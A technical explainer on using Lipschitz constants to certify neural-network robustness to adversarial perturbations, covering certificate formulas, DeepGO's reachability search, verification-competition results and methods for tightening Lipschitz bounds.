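A Lipschitz constant bounds a network's output over a whole perturbation ball at once, with no search through sets of pixels. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes it as a bound on a function's slope. If an output f has constant L, then for every x′ within radius ε of x,

f(x) − Lε ≤ f(x′) ≤ f(x) + Lε

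As Huang and colleagues note, this interval contains every value the output takes in the ball. It may be wider than the reachable output range, which runs from the lowest of those values to the highest.

We can check the bound by hand on a network with two inputs and one output:

f(a, b) = ReLU(3a) + 3 · ReLU(b)

At the input (1, 1), f = 6. Suppose the network answers "yes" when f is above 5 and "no" otherwise. When both inputs are positive, f = 3a + 3b, so the output changes by at most √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 per unit of ℓ2 distance. The function is no steeper anywhere else, because a ReLU with a negative input outputs a constant zero. L is therefore 4.24 in ℓ2 distance.

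For a given radius, the bound gives an output range. At radius 0.1, the output stays within 6 ± 0.42, which is above the threshold of 5, so the answer is "yes" throughout the ball. The bound also gives a certified radius when none has been chosen. The output has to fall by 1 to reach the threshold, which takes a distance of at least 1/4.24 = 0.236. The certified radius is exact in this example, because the input (5/6, 5/6) is 0.236 away and its output is 5.

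The range is more useful when the output is a quantity, such as a steering angle, and the radius is more useful when the output is a label. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* computes a range of confidence for each label, then uses binary search to find the radius at which the ranges of the original label and another label meet. The paper calls this the maximum safe radius, but with three or more classes it may be smaller than the true maximum, because the original label's lowest confidence and the other label's highest may occur at different inputs.

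### Certificates for several classes

A classifier with several scores changes its label when a rival's score overtakes the predicted class's. If each score has Lipschitz constant L, the predicted class can lose at most Lε and a rival can gain at most Lε. The margin m then shrinks by at most 2Lε, so the label cannot change if

ε < m / (2L)

Yang and colleagues prove a version of this rule for any metric, so it also holds for Hamming distance.

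Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derive a different rule from a constant for the whole list of scores. Suppose the list moves by at most Lε in ℓ2 distance. Let u be the predicted class's loss and v the rival's gain. Then:

1. u and v are two entries of the change in the list, so u² + v² ≤ (Lε)².
2. For a fixed u² + v², the sum u + v is largest when u = v, so u + v ≤ √2 · Lε.
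3. The label cannot change if this is less than the margin, which gives

ε < m / (√2 L)

The second rule can certify a smaller radius than the first, even though it divides by √2 instead of 2, because it uses the constant of the whole list of scores rather than that of each score. Suppose ten scores each have constant 3 and all rise and fall together. The list then has constant 3√10 ≈ 9.49, so the first rule certifies a radius of m/6 and the second only m/13.4. With two classes, the second rule always certifies at least as large a radius as the first, provided both constants are exact.

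Both rules allow for the worst change in each score, even if the two changes cannot happen together. If the scores are 3a and 3a − 1, the first is always ahead by 1, so no perturbation changes the label, yet both rules certify a radius of only 1/6. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by using the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the scores. It divides the predicted class's lead over each rival by the constant for that pair, and the smallest result is the certified radius. In this example the difference has constant 0, so the certified radius is unlimited.

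A small L is not enough for robustness. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that rescaling a network's outputs changes L without changing any prediction. Dividing every score by 10 also divides L and the margin by 10, so the certified radius stays the same.

### Why the constant belongs to a distance

Near a given input, a small change δ moves the output by about g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where g is the gradient, the list of slopes for the individual inputs. How large this sum can get depends on which changes the distance allows:

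- Within an ℓ∞ radius of ε, every input can move by ε in the harmful direction, so the output moves by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes.
- Within an ℓ2 radius of ε, the worst change points along the gradient, and the output moves by ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.
- Within an ℓ1 radius of ε, the worst change spends everything on the steepest input, and the output moves by ε times the largest absolute slope.

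For ℓp distance, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, measure the gradient in the dual norm, ℓq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The Lipschitz constant is the largest value of this norm in the region. Weng and colleagues state the result for convex regions, which contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. They extend it to ReLU networks by using slopes in single directions, because these networks have no gradient at the points where a ReLU switches on or off.

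The Lipschitz constant can depend heavily on the choice of distance. A weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values with weights of ±0.01 has constant 30.7 in ℓ∞, 0.55 in ℓ2 and 0.01 in ℓ1. Storing the pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes each constant 255 times smaller. Anyone who reports a Lipschitz constant should therefore state both the distance and the pixel scale.

### Global and local constants

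A global constant holds for every pair of inputs, while a local constant holds only within some distance R of a particular input. The local constant can be smaller because steep parts of the function elsewhere don't affect it. In the two-input network, b has no effect when it is negative, so the ℓ2 constant is 3 within a distance of 1 from the input (1, −1), compared with 4.24 globally.

A certificate from a local constant cannot extend beyond R. At (1, −0.1), the output is 3, so if the threshold is now 2, the margin is 1. The local constant of 3 would give a radius of 0.333, but it holds only up to a distance of 0.1, beyond which b may become positive. The local constant therefore certifies only 0.1, while the global constant certifies 0.236. Hein and Andriushchenko deal with this by trying different values of R and keeping the largest certificate.

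They argue that global constants are poorly suited to classifiers. An ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores within each class and changes sharply between classes, and a global constant reflects only the sharp changes. In their experiments, local bounds were up to eight times smaller than bounds based on global constants. Local bounds take more computation because the constant must be calculated for each image instead of once for all of them.

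### Multiplying the layers

For a large network, nobody can read the constant off a formula as we did for the two-input example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, bound it one layer at a time. If the first layer multiplies distances by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together multiply them by at most L₁L₂. For a network with K layers,

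L ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K

A linear layer computes Wx plus a constant vector, which cancels when we subtract one output from another. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. In ℓ2 distance, this is the largest singular value of W. For other distances, it is the matrix norm induced by the chosen distance (*Parseval Networks*, 2017).

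Tsuzuku and colleagues calculate the operator norm by starting from a random vector and repeatedly applying the layer and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. Stopping early gives a value below the true norm, which would make a certificate unsound, so they add an allowance for the error. The probability that this allowance is too small could be as high as 80% with one starting vector, but they put it below 10⁻¹² with 128.

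Activation functions also have Lipschitz constants. ReLU and tanh have a constant of 1 because their steepest slope is 1. The sigmoid, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), has slope s(1 − s), which is largest at s = 1/2, so its constant is 1/4. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reports that earlier papers gave 1 for the sigmoid, and *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) uses 1/2. Both values are valid upper bounds, but using 1 instead of 1/4 in a network with five sigmoid layers makes the network's bound 4⁵ = 1,024 times larger.

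Underestimating a Lipschitz constant is worse than overestimating it, because certificates based on the underestimate could be false. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13. Treating it as 1 in a network with 12 GELU layers would make the product of the layers' constants about 4.3 times too small.

Some layers do not fit into a simple chain. Many networks have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, so a block with constant L gives a sum with a constant of at most 1 + L. Ten such blocks with L = 1 give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Self-attention, the core operation of language models, usually has no finite global constant because it gets steeper as its inputs grow. Luo and colleagues describe several finite bounds for limited regions, which are enough for a perturbation ball.

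In the two-input network, the first layer multiplies a by 3 and leaves b unchanged, so its ℓ2 constant is 3. The second layer adds the first result to three times the second, so its constant is √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. The product of the two constants is 9.49, more than twice the true value of 4.24. The first layer stretches a the most and the second stretches b the most, so no change to the input gets the full stretch from both. The table compares the product with the true constant for each distance, at the input (1, 1) and with the threshold at 5.

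| Distance | Constant used | L | Output range at radius 0.1 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | True value | 6 | 6 ± 0.60 | 0.167 |
| ℓ∞ | Layer product | 12 | 6 ± 1.20 | 0.083 |
| ℓ2 | True value | 4.24 | 6 ± 0.42 | 0.236 |
| ℓ2 | Layer product | 9.49 | 6 ± 0.95 | 0.105 |
| ℓ1 | True value | 3 | 6 ± 0.30 | 0.333 |
| ℓ1 | Layer product | 9 | 6 ± 0.90 | 0.111 |

At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the layer product gives a range with a lower end of 4.80, which is below the threshold. It therefore fails to certify this radius, even though the answer is safe there.

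The gap tends to grow with depth. Szegedy and colleagues calculated bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The product of these bounds is about 793,000, excluding the layers that normalise contrast. If an image had a margin of 10, the rule for the whole list of scores would certify an ℓ2 radius of about 0.000009. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image, one level in one colour value, gives a distance of 0.0039, so the certificate covers no change to such an image. Szegedy and colleagues stress that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist.

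Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the layer product was for a small four-layer MNIST network with ordinary training. The product was about 40 times the steepest slope they found near the test images. The true global constant may be higher than that slope, so the product may be less than 40 times too large. The median certified radius was 0.012, which covers changing nine pixels by one grey level each, while the median adversarial example they found was 0.97 away. Developers can narrow this gap by calculating tighter constants or by constraining the network during training.

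### Budgets of changed pixels

Every bounded function is Lipschitz in Hamming distance. Two different images are at least 1 apart, so an output that always lies between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than the distance between them. Every confidence score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, however fragile the network. That constant is useless because it allows the confidence to go from 1 to 0 when a single pixel changes. Calling a network Lipschitz in Hamming distance is uninformative unless one also gives a small enough constant.

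Constants for other distances also give bounds for Hamming budgets. If k pixels of a grey-scale image change and every value stays between 0 and 1, the ℓ1 distance is at most k and the ℓ2 distance at most √k. The output therefore changes by at most

k × (ℓ1 constant) and also by at most √k × (ℓ2 constant)

For colour images, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) notes that a change to one pixel with C colour channels has ℓ2 length at most √C. With three channels, we therefore replace k with 3k and √k with √(3k).

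Which bound is smaller depends on how the output's sensitivity is spread over the pixels. Consider two weighted sums of 784 pixels, both with an ℓ2 constant of 0.28, and let five pixels change:

| Weights | ℓ1 constant | Bound from ℓ1 | Bound from ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every pixel | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 0.28 on one pixel, 0 on the rest | 0.28 | 1.40 | 0.63 |

For the second sum, the true maximum is 0.28, because only one pixel matters. Neither bound reflects this, because each summarises all the weights in a single number.

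An ℓ2 certificate larger than √k rules out every attack that changes k grey-scale pixels. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained an MNIST network to have large certificates, and the median was 1.02. Since this is above 1, more than half of the test images are safe from any one-pixel attack. Ruling out two-pixel attacks would require a certificate above 1.41, and ruling out five-pixel attacks would require one above 2.24. Lipschitz certificates are much weaker against few-pixel attacks than those from verifiers such as FocusBranch, but they need far less computation. Once the Lipschitz constant L is known, certifying another image takes only one run of the network.

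Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models*, instead build classifiers to have a small Hamming constant. Their main method covers distances between Hamming and ℓ1, and in the Hamming limit it becomes a deterministic version of randomized ablation. This version averages the network's scores over a fixed set of partly hidden copies of the image. If each pixel is visible in a share q of the copies, changing it can affect only that share of the average, so each averaged score has Hamming constant q.

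Suppose 45 of 784 pixels are visible in each copy, so q = 0.057. If the winning class scores 1 in every copy and the others score 0, the margin is 1 and m/(2L) = 8.7, which certifies eight changed pixels. The exact formula for random ablation certifies 11 in the same case, because the Lipschitz bound counts a copy twice if two of its visible pixels have changed. Levine and Feizi report that the deterministic version performs somewhat worse than the random one but runs much faster, and its certificates have no sampling error.

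### What the bound leaves open

A Lipschitz certificate proves that a model's answer stays the same within a given radius, even if the correct answer changes there. If the radius is too large, the certificate can guarantee wrong answers, as can the valid proof for MNIST digits at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. A better Lipschitz constant would not fix this.

The network may also never produce the values at the ends of the output range for any input in the ball. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the Lipschitz bound for networks that label every pixel of an image, and calls it pessimistic for this reason. One cause is a Lipschitz constant that is too large. For example, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the layer product gives the two-input network a lower limit of 5.05, but the output never falls below 5.58.

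Even the true Lipschitz constant can give a range that includes values the output cannot reach. If a and b are pixel values that cannot exceed 1, the input (1, 1) is already at the maximum, so the output cannot rise above 6, although the bound allows 6.42. The constant may also come from a steep region of the function outside the ball.

A certificate can therefore fail even when every output in the ball is above the threshold. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.2, the layer product gives a lower limit of 4.10, which is below the threshold of 5, but the lowest output in the ball is 5.15. Finding the lowest output for a real network requires searching the ball.

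## Searching for the reachable output range

DeepGO, a tool that Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska introduced in 2018, searches for a network's lowest and highest outputs over a set of inputs. It applies the Lipschitz constant to many small stretches of the input instead of once to the whole perturbation ball, and the range it reports narrows as the search goes on. (An overlapping group built L0-TRE, the grid search over sets of pixels.)

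### What the search has to find

Let w(x) be a number that we calculate from the network's outputs, such as its confidence in one class. A search that stops can only approximate the minimum and maximum of w over the chosen inputs, so the user sets a search tolerance τ. The search must then return a lower end l and an upper end u with

|l − min w| ≤ τ and |u − max w| ≤ τ

This definition comes from *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks*, which describes a later version of the method. The DeepGO paper requires only that l be at least min w − τ and that u be at most max w + τ. One could meet that requirement by reporting the network's output on a single input as both l and u. Even under the better definition, l may be slightly above the true minimum, so a sound range must run from l − τ to u + τ.

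The choice of w determines what the search can show. If w is the highest rival score minus the score of the predicted class, the label cannot change if the maximum of w is below zero. Ruan and colleagues also compare networks by the width of the confidence range, u − l, and call the network with the smaller width more robust. Width alone is a poor measure of safety. With two classes, a confidence range of 49% to 51% includes a change of label, while the much wider range of 60% to 100% does not.

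Every value between the minimum and maximum is the output for some input, provided that the set of inputs is connected, meaning that a continuous path within the set joins any two inputs. A Lipschitz function cannot jump, so w takes every value in between along a path from the input with the lowest output to the one with the highest. DeepGO searches boxes, in which each input coordinate varies between fixed limits, and the straight line between two points of a box stays inside it. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, and although a Hamming ball is not, it is still connected because we can gradually fade the changed pixels of any image in it back to their original values without leaving the ball.

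The argument fails when the inputs are isolated points. If a pixel can only be 0 or 1, the function w(x) = x never outputs 0.5. Image files store whole numbers, so the range may include outputs that no file produces.

### The sawtooth method for one input

Suppose a single input x varies from 0 to 1, w has Lipschitz constant L = 4, and running the network at the two ends gives w(0) = 0.9 and w(1) = 0.7. The output cannot fall by more than 4 per unit, so

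w(x) ≥ 0.9 − 4x and w(x) ≥ 0.7 − 4(1 − x)

These two lines cross at x = 0.525, at a height of −1.2. The minimum of w is therefore at least −1.2, and it is at most 0.7, the lowest output so far. The search then continues as follows:

1. Run the network at the crossing point, 0.525. If the output is 0.6, the minimum is at most 0.6.
2. Draw two lines with slopes of 4 and −4 down from this new point. They cross the old lines at x = 0.3 and x = 0.75, both at a height of −0.3, so the lower bound rises to −0.3.
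3. Run the network at the lowest crossing point that remains, and repeat until the gap between the bounds is at most τ.

For neighbouring samples at a and b, with a < b, the crossing point and its height are

x = (a + b)/2 + (w(a) − w(b))/(2L)

height = (w(a) + w(b))/2 − L(b − a)/2

The table continues the example with outputs of 0.7 at x = 0.3 and 0.66 at x = 0.75.

| Latest input | Output there | Lower bound on the minimum | Upper bound on the minimum |
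|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.7 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.525 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.6 |

On a graph, the lines look like the teeth of a saw. Each new sample replaces one tooth with two, both at a height halfway between the old tooth's height and the new output, here (−1.2 + 0.6)/2 = −0.3. Because the two are equally low, the lower bound can stay the same for a step, as in the third row. Ruan and colleagues state in their convergence proof that the bound rises at every step. The mistake is harmless because the bound never falls, and it rises once the search has replaced every tooth at the lowest height.

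To find the maximum, the search applies the same method to −w.

Once the method has found an output of 0.6, it can skip any tooth that stays above 0.6, because that stretch cannot contain the minimum. If w is constant, it cannot skip any stretch this way. Each tooth is then L/2 times as deep as it is wide, so with L = 4 and τ = 0.01 the search has to divide the interval into at least 200 stretches.

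### Why the cost depends on the free inputs

With two free inputs a and b, DeepGO nests one search inside another:

min w = min over a of [ min over b of w(a, b) ]

The outer search varies a. For each a it tries, an inner search holds a fixed and finds the b that minimizes w(a, b). This minimum, as a function of a, has the same Lipschitz constant as w, because if moving a changes every w(a, b) by at most some amount, it changes the smallest of them by at most that amount too. More inputs require more levels of nesting.

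If each search takes 20 runs of the network, two inputs take 400 runs and eight take 25.6 billion. DeepGO reduces the number of runs by keeping many of the one-dimensional searches open at once and always continuing the most promising one. In the worst case, the number still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This is probably unavoidable, because Ruan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard by encoding 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, as a network with one input per logical variable.

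The number of neurons affects only how long each run takes. A network with ten times as many neurons might take ten times as long to run, but the search does not have to consider each neuron's possible states. This was an advantage in 2018, when exact verifiers struggled with more than a few hundred neurons. However, the number of inputs an attacker may perturb does restrict the method, as Huang and colleagues note in their survey.

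Errors also accumulate across the levels, because each outer search relies on approximate inner minima. With a tolerance of 0.05 at each of eight levels, the total error could reach 0.4. Keeping the total to 0.05 would require a tolerance of about 0.006 per level, which would take many more runs.

### Experiments with two and eight free inputs

Ruan and colleagues first compared DeepGO with SHERLOCK and Reluplex on networks with two inputs and one output. SHERLOCK alternates between a local search and an exact solver. Reluplex checks whether a network has a given property, so finding an output range takes a series of checks.

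| Hidden layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | Timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | Timeout | 5.3 s |
| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | Timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | Timeout | 15.1 s |

Ruan and colleagues report that DeepGO was 36 times as fast as SHERLOCK on average. Most of that lead comes from the last two networks; on the first four together, DeepGO was only 2.2 times as fast. The comparison is also indirect. The times for SHERLOCK and Reluplex come from an earlier paper, which used a 23-core workstation, while DeepGO ran on a laptop. Ruan and colleagues also trained their own six networks on the same data, so the tools did not analyse identical networks. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a lead of several minutes on the larger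 networks, especially since DeepGO had the weaker computer.

A nested search is close to its best case with only two inputs. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, and on them Ruan and colleagues found DeepGO about as fast as a branch-and-bound tool and faster than the others. They again used published times for the other tools.

The larger experiment used seven convolutional networks, with 5 to 19 layers and 95% to 99% accuracy on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Ruan and colleagues chose four groups of eight pixels by hand and let each pixel in a group take any value from 0 to 1. They analysed 20 images, two of each digit, for each combination of network and group, for a total of 560 cases.

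In one case, a network was 99.95% confident that an image showed a 0. DeepGO found that changing the eight pixels could move this confidence anywhere between 74.36% and 99.98%. The confidences add up to 100%, so no other digit could get more than 25.64%, and the label was safe. For an image of a 9 and a different group of pixels, one network's confidence stayed between 94.2% and 100%, while another's could fall to 1.8%, at which point it classified the digit as an 8. None of the seven networks was safe in every case.

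These are small problems. Eight pixels are 4% of a 14 by 14 image, and each proof covers one fixed group of eight. A guarantee against any eight changed pixels would have to cover about 47 trillion groups. The usual MNIST radius of 0.3 in ℓ∞ distance lets all 196 pixels vary at once, which is far more than a nested search can handle.

The result also depends on the error tolerance, which Ruan and colleagues set to 0.05 without specifying whether it applies to the whole search or to each level. They show an image at the lower end of the range, so 74.36% is probably the lowest confidence the search found, not a lower bound on the true minimum. If the total error is at most 0.05, the true minimum is at least 69.36% and the image is still safe. If the errors of eight levels add up to 0.4, the minimum could be about 34%, too low to prove the image safe.

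### When the search guesses the Lipschitz constant

All of this assumes that L is a valid Lipschitz constant. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues suggest estimating it from the samples so far:

L_est = η × the steepest slope between neighbouring samples, with η > 1

In the example, the first two samples give only one slope, 0.2. With η = 1.5, the estimated constant is 0.3 instead of 4. The two lines then cross at a height of 0.65, so the search places the minimum between 0.65 and 0.7. If τ is 0.05, it stops there. But the output at 0.525 is 0.6, so the reported lower bound of 0.65 is false. If the two ends had the same output, the estimated constant would be zero and the method would treat the function as flat.

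Ruan and colleagues argue that the estimate does not affect convergence, because with enough samples the steepest observed slope approaches the steepest true slope. That would be correct if the samples eventually filled the whole interval, but the method is designed to skip stretches that look unpromising, and an estimate that is too low makes it skip too much. If a narrow downward spike lies in a skipped stretch, the search may never sample the steep slopes that would correct the estimate. A real search also stops after finitely many steps, so convergence in the limit would not guarantee that its answer is sound.

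A valid constant rules out such spikes. With L = 4 and two equal outputs at inputs 0.01 apart, w can dip by at most 0.02 between them. Without a valid constant, no method that only runs the network and observes its outputs can rule out a deeper dip from a finite number of samples.

The layer product is a valid constant, but using it makes the search slower. Wu and colleagues write that a loose constant is easy to compute and that a tighter one improves performance. In roughly the worst case for Tsuzuku and colleagues' small MNIST network, the constant is 40 times too large. A nested search can then require 40 times as many evaluations per input, which multiplies to about 6.6 trillion times as many for eight inputs.

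DeepGO's result of 74.36% is therefore proven only if the search used a valid constant, and Ruan and colleagues do not report which constant it used. If the constant was not valid, the result is still good evidence from a careful search, much like L0-TRE's lower bounds.

### Later versions for other kinds of network

*Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* presents DeepAgn, which uses the same search and slope-based estimate. DeepAgn treats the network as a black box, so it can analyse recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The paper proves that recurrent networks are Lipschitz for bounded inputs of a fixed length, by writing out the repeated steps as the layers of an ordinary network.

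One of its experiments shows DeepAgn returning a false safe radius when the constant was fixed at 0.1, an invalid value. With constants of 1 or more, it found the correct radius but took longer as the constant increased. Someone analysing a new network would not know in advance which values were large enough. The experiment also confirmed that the running time grows exponentially with the number of perturbed pixels.

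The paper compares DeepAgn with POPQORN, which calculates certified radii for recurrent networks from their weights. On one MNIST network, the average radius was 0.020 for POPQORN and 0.523 for DeepAgn, while an attack needed 0.843. These figures may not be directly comparable, because the tables do not show how many pixels DeepAgn varied, and its computation grows exponentially with that number, which rules out varying all 784. An attacker who controls only a few pixels usually needs to change each one more, so part of the gap between the two methods may come from DeepAgn varying fewer pixels rather than from looseness in POPQORN's bound. POPQORN was much faster on some networks, taking 1.3 seconds on one where DeepAgn took 254.

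DeepAgn's largest input was a one-second sound clip with 8,000 values, and the search varied seven of them. The paper gives an exact maximum safe radius of 0.1591, but also states that the network remained safe at a perturbation of 0.2. These claims contradict each other if both figures use the same measure.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) applies the method to networks that control a physical system. Its tool, DeepNNC, can also estimate a separate constant for each stretch of the input, which gives a closer fit and faster convergence. The paper calls verification sound at any iteration because the tool overestimates the range, but this too is true only if the estimated constants are large enough.

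### Bounds calculated from the weights

Other verifiers avoid the problem by calculating bounds directly from the network's weights. The simplest method, interval propagation, tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each neuron, layer by layer. It is fast and sound, but it ignores that neurons depend on the same inputs.

The function ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, so its true range is 0 to 0.5 for x between −1 and 1. Interval propagation bounds ReLU(x) between 0 and 1 and −x/2 between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds these bounds to get a range of −0.5 to 1.5. The upper bound of 1.5 would require ReLU(x) to be 1 and −x/2 to be 0.5 at the same x, but the first happens only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

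Linear bound propagation keeps track of x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, which on this interval are

s·x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, for any slope s from 0 to 1

Subtracting x/2 gives an upper bound of exactly 0.5. The lower bound depends on the slope s. Setting s = 0 gives −0.5, while s = 0.5 gives the exact value, 0. Verifiers can adjust these slopes automatically to get the tightest bound.

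In a large network, even the best slopes usually leave a gap. Branch and bound then divides the problem into cases, such as x ≥ 0, where the ReLU equals x, and x < 0, where it equals 0. Its bound is exact in each case. If a case is still undecided, the verifier divides it again. It can split the range of an input, as DeepGO does, or split on whether a particular neuron is active. Splitting on neurons can also take exponential time, but the exponent depends on how many neurons need splitting, not on how many inputs are free.

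### Results from the verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs tools on the same problems on equal-cost hardware. DeepGO and DeepAgn were not entered in 2025 or 2026, so there is no direct comparison, but several entrants used related methods.

α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It came first among seven tools in the 2025 neural network verification competition, solving 2,575 problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, concluded that the best tools were converging on this combination. α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows results for six tools from the 2026 competition, as reported by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th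 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A problem counts as solved if a tool proves the required property or finds a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Method | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds with branching | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Several kinds of bound with branching | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
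| PyRAT | Zonotopes (shapes that track shared inputs) with branching | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | An attack, then linear bounds without branching | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| Agate | Intervals, splitting the inputs | 254 | 0 | 955 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 204 (claimed) | 355 | 2 |

SuperSimple proved about a quarter as many properties as α,β-CROWN. This gap suggests that branching matters but exaggerates how much, because some benchmark designers had removed the problems that simple linear bounds could already solve.

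Agate's 955 failures came largely from a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples, so they are not evidence against interval propagation. All 254 of its proofs were for networks with at most 100 inputs, including 85 of the 139 that the leading tools proved for ACAS Xu. Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them, whichever bound the tool uses.

SobolBox is the tool most similar to DeepGO with an estimated constant. It samples a black-box network, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and treats the result as the output range. Its developer calls its claims that a property holds "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025 it gave 55 wrong answers, more than any other tool, and 437 when the organisers also accepted counterexamples that missed a limit by no more than a millionth. In 2026 it gave two wrong answers.

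The counts of proofs are not fully reliable, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2026, a tool called ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties of two small image transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The competition did not check ACT's other 77 claims, though they may be correct. The benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. Rounding is also a problem. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another.

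Verifiers that use the network's weights now handle far more inputs than DeepGO could. On VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the 2026 competition. Some properties allowed only one pixel to vary and others allowed all of them, though Ladner and colleagues do not give the radii. On a CIFAR-10 network with 57.19% accuracy, trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN certified 35.49% of the test images at the standard ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and left 1.34% undecided after 1,000 seconds each. All 3,072 inputs can vary in that problem, so a nested search with two evaluations per input would need 2³⁰⁷² runs.

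DeepGO was competitive in 2018 on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but in 2026 three tools solved all 186 problems. DeepGO's approach is still useful when few inputs vary and the analyst can run the network but not read its weights. The search needs a valid Lipschitz constant, and calculating one normally requires the weights. A developer could publish the constant without releasing the weights, but the search would be practical only if the constant were small.

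## Making the Lipschitz constant small enough to be useful

For ordinary deep networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is far too large to certify a useful radius. AlexNet's product was about 793,000 with the weights that Szegedy and colleagues used. Scaman and Virmaux calculated about 36 million with different weights in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018).

Much of this is overestimation. Scaman and Virmaux also trained networks with only two inputs, where a grid search can find the steepest slope almost exactly. The product was 33.0 for four layers and 19,248 for ten, while the steepest slopes were 6.6 and 17.1. Misaligned layers explain part of the gap. If the directions of greatest stretch in two wide layers are random, a ReLU between them can pass on at most 1/π of the stretch, so in the ideal case the product is too large by a factor of π for every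 ReLU layer.

One remedy is to estimate the constant better, and another is to design networks whose constant is small and known in advance.

### Better bounds for an existing network

A ReLU network is linear as long as no ReLU switches on or off. In a network with two linear layers, the slope is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest operator norm of W₂DW₁ over all the patterns of active ReLUs that occur, and 100 hidden neurons allow up to about 10³⁰ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for these two-layer networks. They chose weights for which finding the pattern with the largest norm amounts to maximising a convex quadratic over a hypercube, a known NP-hard problem.

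Their own method, SeqLip, searches the patterns between each pair of neighbouring layers separately. It reduced the AlexNet figure to 5.45 million. But for large layers it uses a greedy search and keeps only the 200 largest singular values, so it can miss the worst pattern and return a number below the true constant. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024) left SeqLip out of their comparison in *ECLipsE* because it is not a true upper bound.

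LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives valid bounds that are often much tighter than the layer product. If a ReLU's input changes by v, its output changes by some u with u² ≤ uv. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a coefficient and adds the results to bound the whole network. A semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation over matrices, finds the coefficients that give the smallest bound.

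The absolute value |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how this works. Its true constant is 1, but the ℓ2 layer product is √2 × √2 = 2. If x changes by d, let the two ReLUs change by p and q. Then p² ≤ pd and q² ≤ −qd, and the output changes by p + q, where

(p + q)² = d² + 2(p² − pd) + 2(q² + qd) − (d − p + q)²

The two brackets with a factor of 2 are never positive, and the last term subtracts a square, so (p + q)² ≤ d². This proves the exact constant of 1, using a weight of 2 on each neuron. The same method gives the true constant of 4.24 for the earlier example ReLU(3a) + 3 · ReLU(b), whose ℓ2 layer product is 9.49.

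LipSDP is slow on large networks. According to Xu and Sivaranjani, its computing time is proportional to N⁴M⁴ for a network with N layers of M neurons each, so doubling the depth multiplies the time by 16. Their own method, ECLipsE, solves one small problem per layer, and its computing time is proportional to NM⁴. A faster version replaces each small problem with a formula. It took 16 seconds on a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, whereas ECLipsE exceeded the 30-minute limit once the layers had 300 neurons. These were fully connected networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani leave methods designed for convolutional networks to future work.

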